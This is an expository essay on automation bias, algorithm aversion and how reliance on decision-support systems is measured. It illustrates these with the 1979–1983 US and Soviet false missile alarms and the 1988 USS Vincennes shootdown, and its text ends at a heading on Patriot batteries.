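# Human trust in machine recommendations and failure analysis after a wrong output

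## What trust, reliance and automation bias mean, and how they are measured

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a recommendation but formally leaves the decision to that person. Armies use such systems to pick out targets, hospitals use them to flag tumours on scans, and intelligence agencies use them to sort intercepted messages. Psychologists and engineers have studied how people respond to automated advice for more than forty years, at first mostly in aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms. They have found that people make two opposite errors, accepting wrong recommendations and rejecting correct ones.

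Suppose a commander's screen shows a building marked as an enemy command post, with a confidence score of 90% and no reasons. Whether the commander should act on it depends on how often the software is right about buildings like this one, and on what else the commander can check in the time available. If the building turns out to be a clinic, finding out why the software marked it depends on what records exist and whether anyone can get an explanation from the software. These problems are connected, since a commander who never learns why last month's recommendation was wrong has little basis for judging today's.

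### The terms

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a belief or an act, but researchers separate the two. Trust is a person's belief that a system's advice is likely to be right, and reliance is what the person does with the advice, whatever they believe about it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) starts from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that an automated agent will help a person reach a goal under "uncertainty and vulnerability". Vulnerability matters because a commander, for example, would need trust much less if a strike could be taken back.

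Lee and See judge trust by whether it is calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with how often the system is right in the situation at hand. If the targeting software is right 95% of the time about vehicles in open desert but 60% of the time about buildings in a town, a commander with calibrated trust acts quickly on its recommendations in the desert and checks them in the town. A commander who went by the software's average accuracy would trust it too little in the desert and too much in the town.

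In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished ordinary use of automation from three ways people go wrong with it: misuse (relying on it too much), disuse (relying on it too little) and abuse (imposing it without regard to the people it affects). Abuse is the fault of whoever installs the system, and the operator may have no say in it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) still builds on this list.

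Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission and omission. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when the commander strikes the clinic. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when the software does not mark a real command post in plain view on the drone footage, and nobody looks. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes a weak form from a strong one, a difference that bears on blame. In the weak form, people follow the system without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach. In the strong form, they know of the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. A better display might cure the weak form but would do little for the strong form, because the person has already seen the evidence and set it aside.

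Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting a machine's advice when one would accept the same advice from a person, or when the advice is known to be reliable.

An opaque system is one whose users, and often its makers, cannot say why a given input produced a given output. Many current AI systems are opaque because nobody wrote their rules. Training adjusted millions or billions of numbers until the outputs were right often enough, and reading those numbers does not explain any single output. Opacity differs from secrecy, where a company or an army knows the reason but withholds it, and a court order can force its release. It also differs from complexity. A radar may run on a million lines of code, but an engineer with the code and enough weeks can trace an output to the lines that produced it. Opacity also differs from a user's lack of training, which a course can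 fix. All four look the same to a commander, who sees a marked building and no reason for the marking. The differences become clear later, when an investigator asks for the reason and learns that someone is withholding it, that finding it will take months, or that nobody knows it.

An independent check uses evidence that the recommendation was not based on. If software marked a building from drone footage, a report from someone who walked past the building yesterday is an independent check. A second officer who watches the same footage gives a second opinion on the same evidence.

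### Two rates, and why stated trust cannot replace them

An experiment on reliance has to measure both the share of wrong recommendations that people follow and the share of right recommendations that they reject. Either rate alone is not enough, because a person who pays no attention can get a perfect score on the first by rejecting everything, or on the second by accepting everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* similarly concludes that tests of skill with AI should combine catching errors and leaving correct output alone in one measurement.

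Many experiments do not report over-reliance and under-reliance separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, selected because they measured appropriate reliance objectively. Thirteen reported a separate rate for over-reliance, and only eight did so for under-reliance. The most common measure, used in 16 experiments, was the accuracy of the final decision, which combines the two errors. Eight measured how often people agreed with the AI, a figure that rises with each agreement whether the AI is right or wrong.

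Agreement with a recommendation is also no evidence of reliance if the person had already reached the same judgement, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. If the commander had already decided that the building was a command post, for example, the recommendation changed nothing. Most experimenters therefore now ask for a judgement, show the advice, and ask again, as 20 of the 22 experiments did. They can then measure how often people switch when they began wrong and the AI was right, and how often people keep their answer when they began right and the AI was wrong.

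Experiments that ask people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's recommendation may understate over-reliance in the field, by an unknown amount. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024) in which people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view were more likely to go along with it when it was wrong. In a command post, the recommendation usually arrives first. The participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were lay people or crowd workers, but researchers have since tested West Point cadets, Israeli soldiers and practising doctors, whose training and stakes are closer to those of the people who use these systems.

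Asking people how much they trust a system is no substitute for measuring how often they follow its right and wrong advice, though it is far easier. People with high trust tend to follow advice whether it is right or wrong, so a trust score doesn't show whether they can tell the two apart. Trust scores also don't predict behaviour very well. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the relation between trust and reliance is not linear, and in one experiment that Romeo and Conti review, trust accounted for at most 24.1% of the variation in reliance. A person may rely on a system they distrust because they have no alternative. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), also in that review, tested designs that made people think before accepting advice, for example by having them decide first. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs, but trusted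 and liked them less than the easier ones.

### Why people follow wrong advice

The cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge anticipated much of the trouble in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch a machine that seldom fails and take over when it does. Watching is tiring, and the operator no longer gets the practice needed to take over. Ironically, better automation therefore calls for more operator training.

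The classic laboratory test, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), compared errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Aviation Today (2000) described it as a study of 80 student volunteers in two groups, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, details what appears to be the same experiment. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a point on a map. There were 100 such events over eight flights. Half the students had the aid, which gave no prompt for six events and a wrong instruction for six others. These students could always check the aid against the gauges and map on the same screen, and the experimenters told them that the aid could fail but the gauges and map never did.

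Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to flag, while students without any aid missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted them. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and one student followed none. Overall, however, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 out of 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that the unaided students outperformed the others, but in the NASA figures this is true only for the events that the aid missed. An aid can reduce the total number of errors and still cause a cluster of new ones where it fails.

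The students' failure to check the aid was a bias, because checking took no extra time or effort and they knew the check was perfectly accurate. Following a system that is usually right without checking it can be sensible when checking takes a lot of time and effort. The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated it, guessing that it was right about 81% of the time when its alerts and its instructions were each 94% reliable. However, the participants were undergraduates earning course credit, and they faced no penalty for pressing the wrong button.

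Automation bias probably has several causes, and the best supported is the habit of saving mental effort. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, call the preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor of automation bias. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions, drawn from tables in company reports. People who had to correct wrong suggestions let more of them through than people who only had to flag them. Reviewers may also let more errors through wherever accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference in the experiment. The strongest predictor was attitude, which the researchers had measured a week earlier in what looked like an unrelated survey. People sceptical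 of AI caught more errors than people who favoured automation.

People usually name workload and time pressure first as causes of automation bias, but the evidence for these is less clear. Romeo and Conti cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), which found that people place more undue trust in an output the harder it is to verify. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) calls the findings on time pressure mixed. Rice and colleagues (2008) found that people depended more on automation under time limits, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that they depended on it less. The effect seems to vary with the task. People under pressure may accept the most readily available answer, or they may use their own judgement because reading the machine's advice also takes time. Evidence that a commander was rushed therefore does not prove that he or she relied on the software.

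A long record of correct outputs also increases reliance. If a system is right 95% of the time, someone who checks every recommendation confirms on average nineteen for every error they find, and each confirmation makes checking seem more like wasted effort. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2022), people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. Bainbridge's worry about lost practice also has some recent support. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to find tumours unaided was about 6% lower after some months of working with AI.

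In Skitka's experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. They answered that question afterwards, so some may have been excusing themselves. In a follow-up, 48 students worked alone and 96 in pairs, and the pairs made as many errors as the individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen did not help either. Students ordered to check every instruction followed an average of 3.31 of six wrong ones, against 3.84 after ordinary training, which was not a reliable improvement. Explaining beforehand that people over-rely on such aids, and how the errors come about, lowered the average to 2.59 but did not reduce omission errors.

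Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make professional pilots of highly automated aircraft feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, whether or not the researchers had prompted them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only in a post hoc analysis, and it could simply mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. In a study of personnel selection by Kupfer and colleagues (2023), reviewed by Romeo and Conti, people checked more when warned that the AI might err, but not when their responsibility was stressed. On this evidence, telling an officer "you are responsible for the decision" looks like a weak safeguard, and explaining how the system tends to fail looks somewhat better.

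### Why people reject right advice

The best-known cause of under-reliance is a visible mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In three of them, participants forecast how well business-school students had done from their application data. In the other two, they ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts. In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see the model's results, a human forecaster's results, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model or the human would determine their bonus. The human forecaster was usually the participant, but in one study it was another person.

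The model forecast better than the humans every time, with human errors 15 to 29% larger in the business-school task and 90 to 97% larger in the airline task. People who had watched the model perform were nevertheless less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of results, 610 saw the model beat the human, and this group was still among the least likely to choose the model. Participants' confidence ratings may explain this. Seeing the model err lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human err lowered confidence in the human in only one, even though the human's errors were larger. Most people who were equally confident in the two still bet on the human.

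Among participants who had seen the model outperform the human, the effect was statistically significant in only three of the four studies. More important for a command post, participants chose once for all future forecasts, whereas a commander accepts or rejects one recommendation at a time. The findings of Dietvorst and colleagues are therefore more relevant to whether a unit keeps using a system after its first serious error than to how an officer handles each later recommendation.

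The same person can thus both over-rely and under-rely on the same system. People stop checking its outputs after a long run of good ones, and they start disregarding them after one conspicuous failure. Neither response depends on how accurate the system is in the case at hand.

Recent reviews complicate the earlier findings but don't overturn them. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in total; 11 of the experiments were in health care and five in national security. Most found that people followed wrong AI advice, but a few did not. In a Dutch study of employment decisions by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), people followed the algorithm selectively, when its advice matched a stereotype they already held. Across the experiments, professional experience was the most consistent protection, though not a complete one, and explanations from the AI often raised acceptance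 without improving decisions. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that the size and persistence of automation bias vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. No single rate of automation bias applies across settings, so an organisation that wants to know its own rates has to measure them with its own people and system.

### What a human review is worth

Whether a human reviewer helps depends on both rates. Suppose software produces 1,000 target recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and each calls for a yes or a no, so that rejecting a wrong one corrects it and rejecting a right one creates a new error.

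| Reviewer | Wrong ones followed | Right ones rejected | Errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Catches 60% of wrong ones, overturns 5% of right ones | 20 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| Catches 60% of wrong ones, overturns 2% of right ones | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Catches none, overturns 2% of right ones | 50 | 19 | 69 |

A reviewer who catches 60% of a system's errors can still increase the total by overturning right recommendations. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the reviewer removes 30 errors, but overturning 5% of the 950 right recommendations adds 47.5 on average. That leaves 67.5 errors, compared with 50 without review. At 2% overturned, the total falls to 39. The break-even rate is about 3.2%, which is the 30 errors caught divided by the 950 right recommendations. This rate falls as the software improves. With only 10 wrong recommendations in 1,000, the same reviewer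 would break even at about 0.6%.

This count treats all errors as equal, but a commander may not. The reviewer who overturns 5% prevents 30 strikes on wrong targets and 47.5 on real ones. If a strike on a clinic is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a missed command post, the review is worth having. Most people would put the ratio much higher, but that is a judgement about harm that accuracy figures cannot settle.

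The 60% also depends on what the reviewer can see. If the software misread a photograph, a careful second look may catch the mistake. But if an old database entry lists the clinic as a barracks, and the reviewer has only that entry and the recommendation based on it, the recommendation will match the entry. Even a diligent reviewer may then catch none of the 50, and every right recommendation they overturn makes the total worse. Catching those errors takes an independent check, such as a recent photograph or a call to someone who knows the street.

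## False missile warnings in the United States and the Soviet Union, 1979–1983

Between November 1979 and September 1983, warning computers in the United States and the Soviet Union reported nuclear attacks that were not happening. The officers on duty had minutes to decide whether to believe the warnings, but they could check them against other sensors. In the American cases, engineers could later take the machinery apart.

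### Satellites and ground radar

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado, gathered data from all the American warning sensors. It sent its analysis to the Pentagon's command centre, an alternate centre in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how readings from different sensors are checked against each other. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later. Engineers call this "dual phenomenology" because the two sensors respond to different physical effects.

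Radar is an independent check on satellite warnings because a satellite may register something hot or bright on the ground as a rocket motor, but radar would have no missile to track. Radar also makes mistakes. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the Oregon coast reported an old rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, a White House military aide woken by the warning, said it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

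The check takes time, but a land-based missile could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine could arrive much sooner. Officers at the four posts therefore conferred by telephone as soon as a sensor detected anything. If they suspected a threat, they called a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders. A third kind of conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one. In 1979 the posts held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about possible threats to North America. Officers thus had long experience of warnings that turned out not to be attacks. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told President Carter of seven false alarms since 1960, and in each case NORAD's commander had rated his confidence in the warning as "no".

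### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at all four command posts showed a full-scale Soviet attack (Wright, 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The best official account is Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memorandum to President Carter, which Odom forwarded (1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). Brown admitted that NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false. But the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who received some sensor data directly, noticed the contradiction within a minute, and the commanders judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

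By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Kimball (2019) wrote that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that the military had not activated any nuclear-armed aircraft.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records with commentary, reports that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and that the simulated data passed into the live display in a way nobody could explain. Newspapers had wrongly reported that someone loaded an exercise tape by mistake. The collection also quotes a well-known story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defense secretary, in which the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned the attack was not real. The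 Archive dates this episode to November 1979 and Kimball dates it to June 1980, so the story is poor evidence of how far either alarm went.

### June 1980: changing numbers

The next alarms looked much less like an attack. Brown listed the missile counts for Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). *3/6 June False Indications*, by a NORAD officer, Budura (1980), recorded the posts where staff saw nothing.

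| Date | SAC | Pentagon | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 | none | 9,000 |
| 3 June | 2, then 200, later 2,020 | 200, then 220 | none |
| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 |

The false display on 28 May lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it. On 3 June, at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, where nobody had any sign of a launch. SAC nevertheless sent its bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft within two minutes and had them start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly landed.

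Air Force personnel later gave the senators three reasons for their doubts: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the command posts had different information. Brown wrote that duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning because the boards that showed the computer's count also showed the sensor readings, which were blank.

Even so, the alert lasted 33 minutes. Pavel Podvig, a nuclear arms analyst, reconstructed the timeline from declassified records for his research project, Russian Nuclear Forces (2023). NORAD had judged the data false by 2:40, yet at 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which led Pacific Command to launch its own airborne command post. Hart and Goldwater accepted that the officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig thinks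 this account is far too generous. He finds no reasonable explanation for the conference and concludes that the operators gave a lot of weight to random numbers that the sensor data contradicted.

The officers' words and actions fit the distinction between trust and reliance. They didn't believe what the screen showed, but they responded to it because their procedures required them to.

### September 1983: five missiles

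The Soviet alarm came at a worse moment in the Cold War, while the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow just after midnight on 26 September 1983. His computer reported that a missile had left the United States, and then four more. If they were real, they would arrive in about half an hour, and ground radar would not detect them for some minutes.

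Petrov's reasoning during the alert is known mainly from interviews he gave many years later. According to Physics Today, he said that the Americans would have opened a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles, and that he distrusted the satellites. Ground radar, which he considered more reliable, showed nothing. According to The Register (2013), the radar confirmed his decision afterwards, so at first he seems to have relied only on the small number of missiles and his distrust of the satellites.

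Accounts also differ on what Petrov did. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, based on an interview with him, he broke his instructions by dismissing the alarm without reporting the missiles to his superiors. In other accounts, he telephoned his superiors and told them it was a false alarm. In an earlier article for Russian Nuclear Forces (2022), Podvig questions the popular story that Petrov averted a full-scale nuclear war.

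In The Register's account of Petrov's reprimand, investigators faulted him for failing to write up his log correctly, and he never got his promotion. Petrov said this was because, if the army had decorated him, "someone would have had to take the rap", above all the developers of the system. That may well be true, but he was not a neutral witness on this point either.

### Did distrust save the day?

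An officer who dismissed every warning without checking it would have been right in all of these cases. No real attack came, so nobody knows how often the same officers would have dismissed a true warning.

The American officers had good reasons for doubt, because in a real attack the satellites would have detected the launches and the four screens would have matched. Petrov's reasons were weaker because they would have applied equally to a real attack. He would have distrusted the satellites just as much, and five missiles would still have seemed too few to him. Only the radar could settle the question. He told the BBC he had known that nobody could correct his mistake if he made one, but this is probably too strong, since radar would have shown real missiles some minutes later. By then the Soviet leaders would have lost part of their warning time, which was half an hour at most, and that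 loss could still have been fatal.

Each false alarm also gave officers a reason to doubt the next warning. In a memorandum from the autumn of 1979, published by the National Security Archive (2019), Odom argued against launching missiles on electronic warning alone because the systems were "just not good enough". Brown had the opposite worry after June 1980, and told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater asked, but did not answer, whether the controllers, who had handled the erroneous data well, could have coped with a real attack that began with such data.

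The best approach in the records is to match the action to the strength of the evidence. Starting a bomber's engines is easy to undo, so SAC could do it on a doubtful warning, and the senators called this prudent. Launching missiles is irreversible, so it needs far stronger evidence. Podvig partly accepts this argument for 3 June but finds SAC's actions on 6 June harder to defend. SAC sent its crews out again that day although everyone knew the system was producing false messages. It then kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the other posts had agreed that there was no attack.

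### How investigators traced the faults

Investigators never fully explained the alarm of 1979. A board similar to those that investigate aircraft accidents worked for four months but could not reproduce the exact failure, and Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. Whatever the cause, running simulated attacks on a separate computer would keep them off live screens. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm, but the request failed for lack of funds. Afterwards the Air Force set up a separate test centre at a cost of $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

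Investigators found out more about the 1980 alarms. The day after the alarm of 3 June, Brzezinski told Carter in *Missile Warning Incident* that the Pentagon did not yet know the cause. But the differences between the displays already narrowed the search. The posts that received NORAD's messages saw missiles, while the sensors had detected none and NORAD's own screen, which got its data by a separate route, showed none. The error therefore had to arise after the main computers' analysis, on the way to the other posts.

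NORAD's staff analysed recordings of the data, installed a software trap to catch the error if it came back, and returned the computers to their configuration of 3 June. On the afternoon of 6 June the false missiles reappeared. The trap did not identify the error at once, and because NORAD was testing on the live system, SAC's crews went to their aircraft again. Hart and Goldwater treat this as a reproduction of the fault, though Podvig is unsure whether the tests caused it or it returned by chance. Investigators now had three events with the same computer configuration and the same sudden, large counts.

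Investigators traced these false warnings to a communications multiplexer, a small computer that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other posts. To show that the lines were working, the multiplexer constantly sent a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so that 000 might become 002 or 200. Three laboratories examined the tarnish on the chip's pins and ruled it out as the cause. Ford Aerospace, working with NORAD's engineers, concluded that the chip itself had failed.

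This evidence was strong but not conclusive. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter marked the sentence with an exclamation mark. Podvig also points out that stray 2s can't account for the 9,000 missiles reported on 28 May or the 6 reported on 6 June.

The main repairs would work whichever part had failed. NORAD replaced the line-check message with one that contained no missile count, so a wrong digit could no longer look like an attack. New software compared outgoing messages with the data that had gone into them, and a new screen let NORAD's staff see what they were sending to the other posts, which they had been unable to do before. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the crews on any indication of attack. Under most conditions, the new orders required the officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor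 data first, a check that SAC had already been able to make.

GAO attributed the false alarms to faulty procedures and missing checks on outgoing messages. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the Archive summarises, accuses defence officials of blaming organisational failings on cheap chips and wrong tapes. In 1985 GAO found that NORAD had addressed the known causes but that false warnings were still occurring.

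The Soviet alarm had a different kind of cause. The satellites detected sunlight reflected from clouds, and the computer misidentified it as missile launches. According to The Register, the software should have filtered out such reflections, but its parameters were wrong. Hart and Goldwater reported that American satellites also detected natural phenomena that resembled a missile's heat. That makes the sunlight explanation plausible, but outsiders cannot follow the Soviet investigation step by step as they can the American one.

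The American investigators succeeded in 1980 because their system, though complex, could be understood. It had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, but each part had a documented job. Technicians could check over 3,000 wires against the drawings, and they corrected mistakes in both the wiring and the drawings. Engineers knew that the multiplexer should be sending zeros, so they could recognize a 2 as an error and look for the component that had produced it. They could also restore the old configuration and wait for the fault to recur, or bypass the multiplexer with a backup computer that used different hardware and software. A learned model has no such part to remove, even when replay reproduces its error. Podvig sees the same difficulty during an alarm. In 1980 SAC's officers could call NORAD, where the staff could look at the sensors, but if an AI system had produced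 the screen, the people who answered might not know how it had done so.

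## Two air-defence errors: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot batteries in 2003

The officers who doubted the false missile warnings could check other sensors before anyone fired, but air-defence crews may have a minute or less to decide whether to fire. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. They believed it was a fighter descending towards them, but the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing steadily. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system relied on false computer reports of incoming missiles and shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

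### Seven minutes in the Strait of Hormuz

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers and displays and can track many aircraft at once. Rear Admiral William Fogarty of US Central Command, which directed American forces in the region, led the official inquiry. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) consists of his findings and his superiors' comments.

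That morning the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and American intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas at 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late. Its route to Dubai took it towards the ship.

| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | What the crew did |
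|---|---|---|---|
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | An operator has already marked the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | An officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and the captain raises a hand to show he has heard |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain, who had planned to fire at this distance, holds back |
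| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | The captain decides to fire later in this minute, after calls that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |

Much of the crew's belief came from an identification code. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio query to an aircraft, whose transponder answers with a code. Civil and military aircraft both answer in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent the Mode III code 6760 throughout, and Airbus had never delivered an airliner with Mode II equipment. But at about 06:50 the identification supervisor saw the Mode II code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

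Fogarty traced the mistake to the supervisor's IFF unit. The supervisor selected Flight 655 on his display as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the unit kept picking up replies from around the airfield because an operator had to change its range setting by hand. A military aircraft on the ground there probably answered, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried its reply to the ship. Aegis's main computers, which matched each reply to a particular aircraft, held no Mode II code for Flight 655. Another operator nevertheless typed "F-14" beside its symbol on the large screen shared by the captain and his senior officers.

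The captain, Will Rogers, heard correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the sailor who coordinated the tactical information began calling out that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. Rogers was busy with the gunboats and relied on his anti-air warfare officer, who passed the calls on to him. This officer had the true altitude on a small readout directly in front of him. He told investigators that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first call of a descent.

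Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. An aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and this one was flying straight at the ship without answering its radio warnings. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency. Crowe told reporters that Rogers never got clear evidence that the aircraft "had not come to participate" in the fighting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. By that standard, the crew needed proof that the aircraft was harmless, and its failure to answer counted against it.

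### What the tapes showed

Couriers took the ship's magnetic tapes to a naval laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, where analysts reconstructed the flight second by second. The tapes held two separate altitude measurements. The radar figure rose steadily to 13,500 feet, and the airliner's transponder gave 12,900 feet three seconds before the first missile hit. Testimony from USS Sides, an American frigate about 18 miles away, supported the climb and the transponder code 6760.

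The Vincennes had instead reported to its superiors that the aircraft was at 7,800 feet and descending, flying at 445 knots and sending the F-14's code. According to the tapes, it was flying at 385 knots when the first missile left the ship. Several of the crew remembered the figure of 7,800 feet, and one told investigators he could not get it out of his mind. Fogarty concluded that another man had remembered a real reading from the wrong moment. The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, but 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea. Without the tapes, investigators might well have believed the several witnesses who agreed with one another and with the ship's own message.

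The tapes did not show why the crew thought the aircraft was descending. Fogarty called in two Navy medical officers, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress expects a certain course of events and unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit it. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have read out the distance, which was falling, instead of the altitude. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on how military software development contributes to accidents, reports that later studies put more weight on awkward displays and too much information.

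A third explanation is that the crew confused two aircraft because the computers had changed Flight 655's number. The flight was first 4474 on the Vincennes and then became 4131, the number that the Sides had given it. In the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asks for an update on 4474 and hears that it is descending at 450 knots. The report was accurate for 4474, but by then that number belonged to an American jet far away. Fogarty's timeline fits this account in part. At 06:52 one operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the speed in the ship's report.

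Fogarty rejected a mix-up of track numbers because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that doesn't settle what happened with 4474. However, 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator looked it up, and the last reports that the aircraft was descending came after that. The mix-up may therefore explain the wrong speed better than it explains the wrong altitude.

The displays made any of these mistakes easier to make. The large screen could not show altitude, and the small readouts showed the current altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, while the ship was in combat. According to *Machine Failing*, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s. The official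 report mentions Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, written from leaks of Fogarty's findings, also blamed the sailors who misread the data.

### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

The shootdown is now cited as an example of algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. The investigation does not support this. Aegis gave the operators the aircraft's number, position, course, speed, altitude and IFF code, but its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. The labels "unknown, assumed enemy" and "F-14" both came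 from the crew.

Aegis displayed data that fitted an airliner, including a steady climb and a civil code along a known air route. This was good evidence but not proof, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III codes and sometimes flew along civil routes. Fogarty claimed only that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied solely on the system's data.

The crew believed their colleagues' spoken reports over measurements they could have read themselves. They did not reject a machine's recommendation, because Aegis had not made one. Some of the crew had read the measurements correctly. The ship's radio warning at 20 miles gave the airliner's altitude as 10,000 feet, which matched the system's data, and the officer who suggested that the plane was an airliner had noticed it was climbing. But officers who looked at the large screen saw a colleague's guess, "F-14", displayed alongside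 the radar's measurements.

### How a Patriot battery classifies and fires

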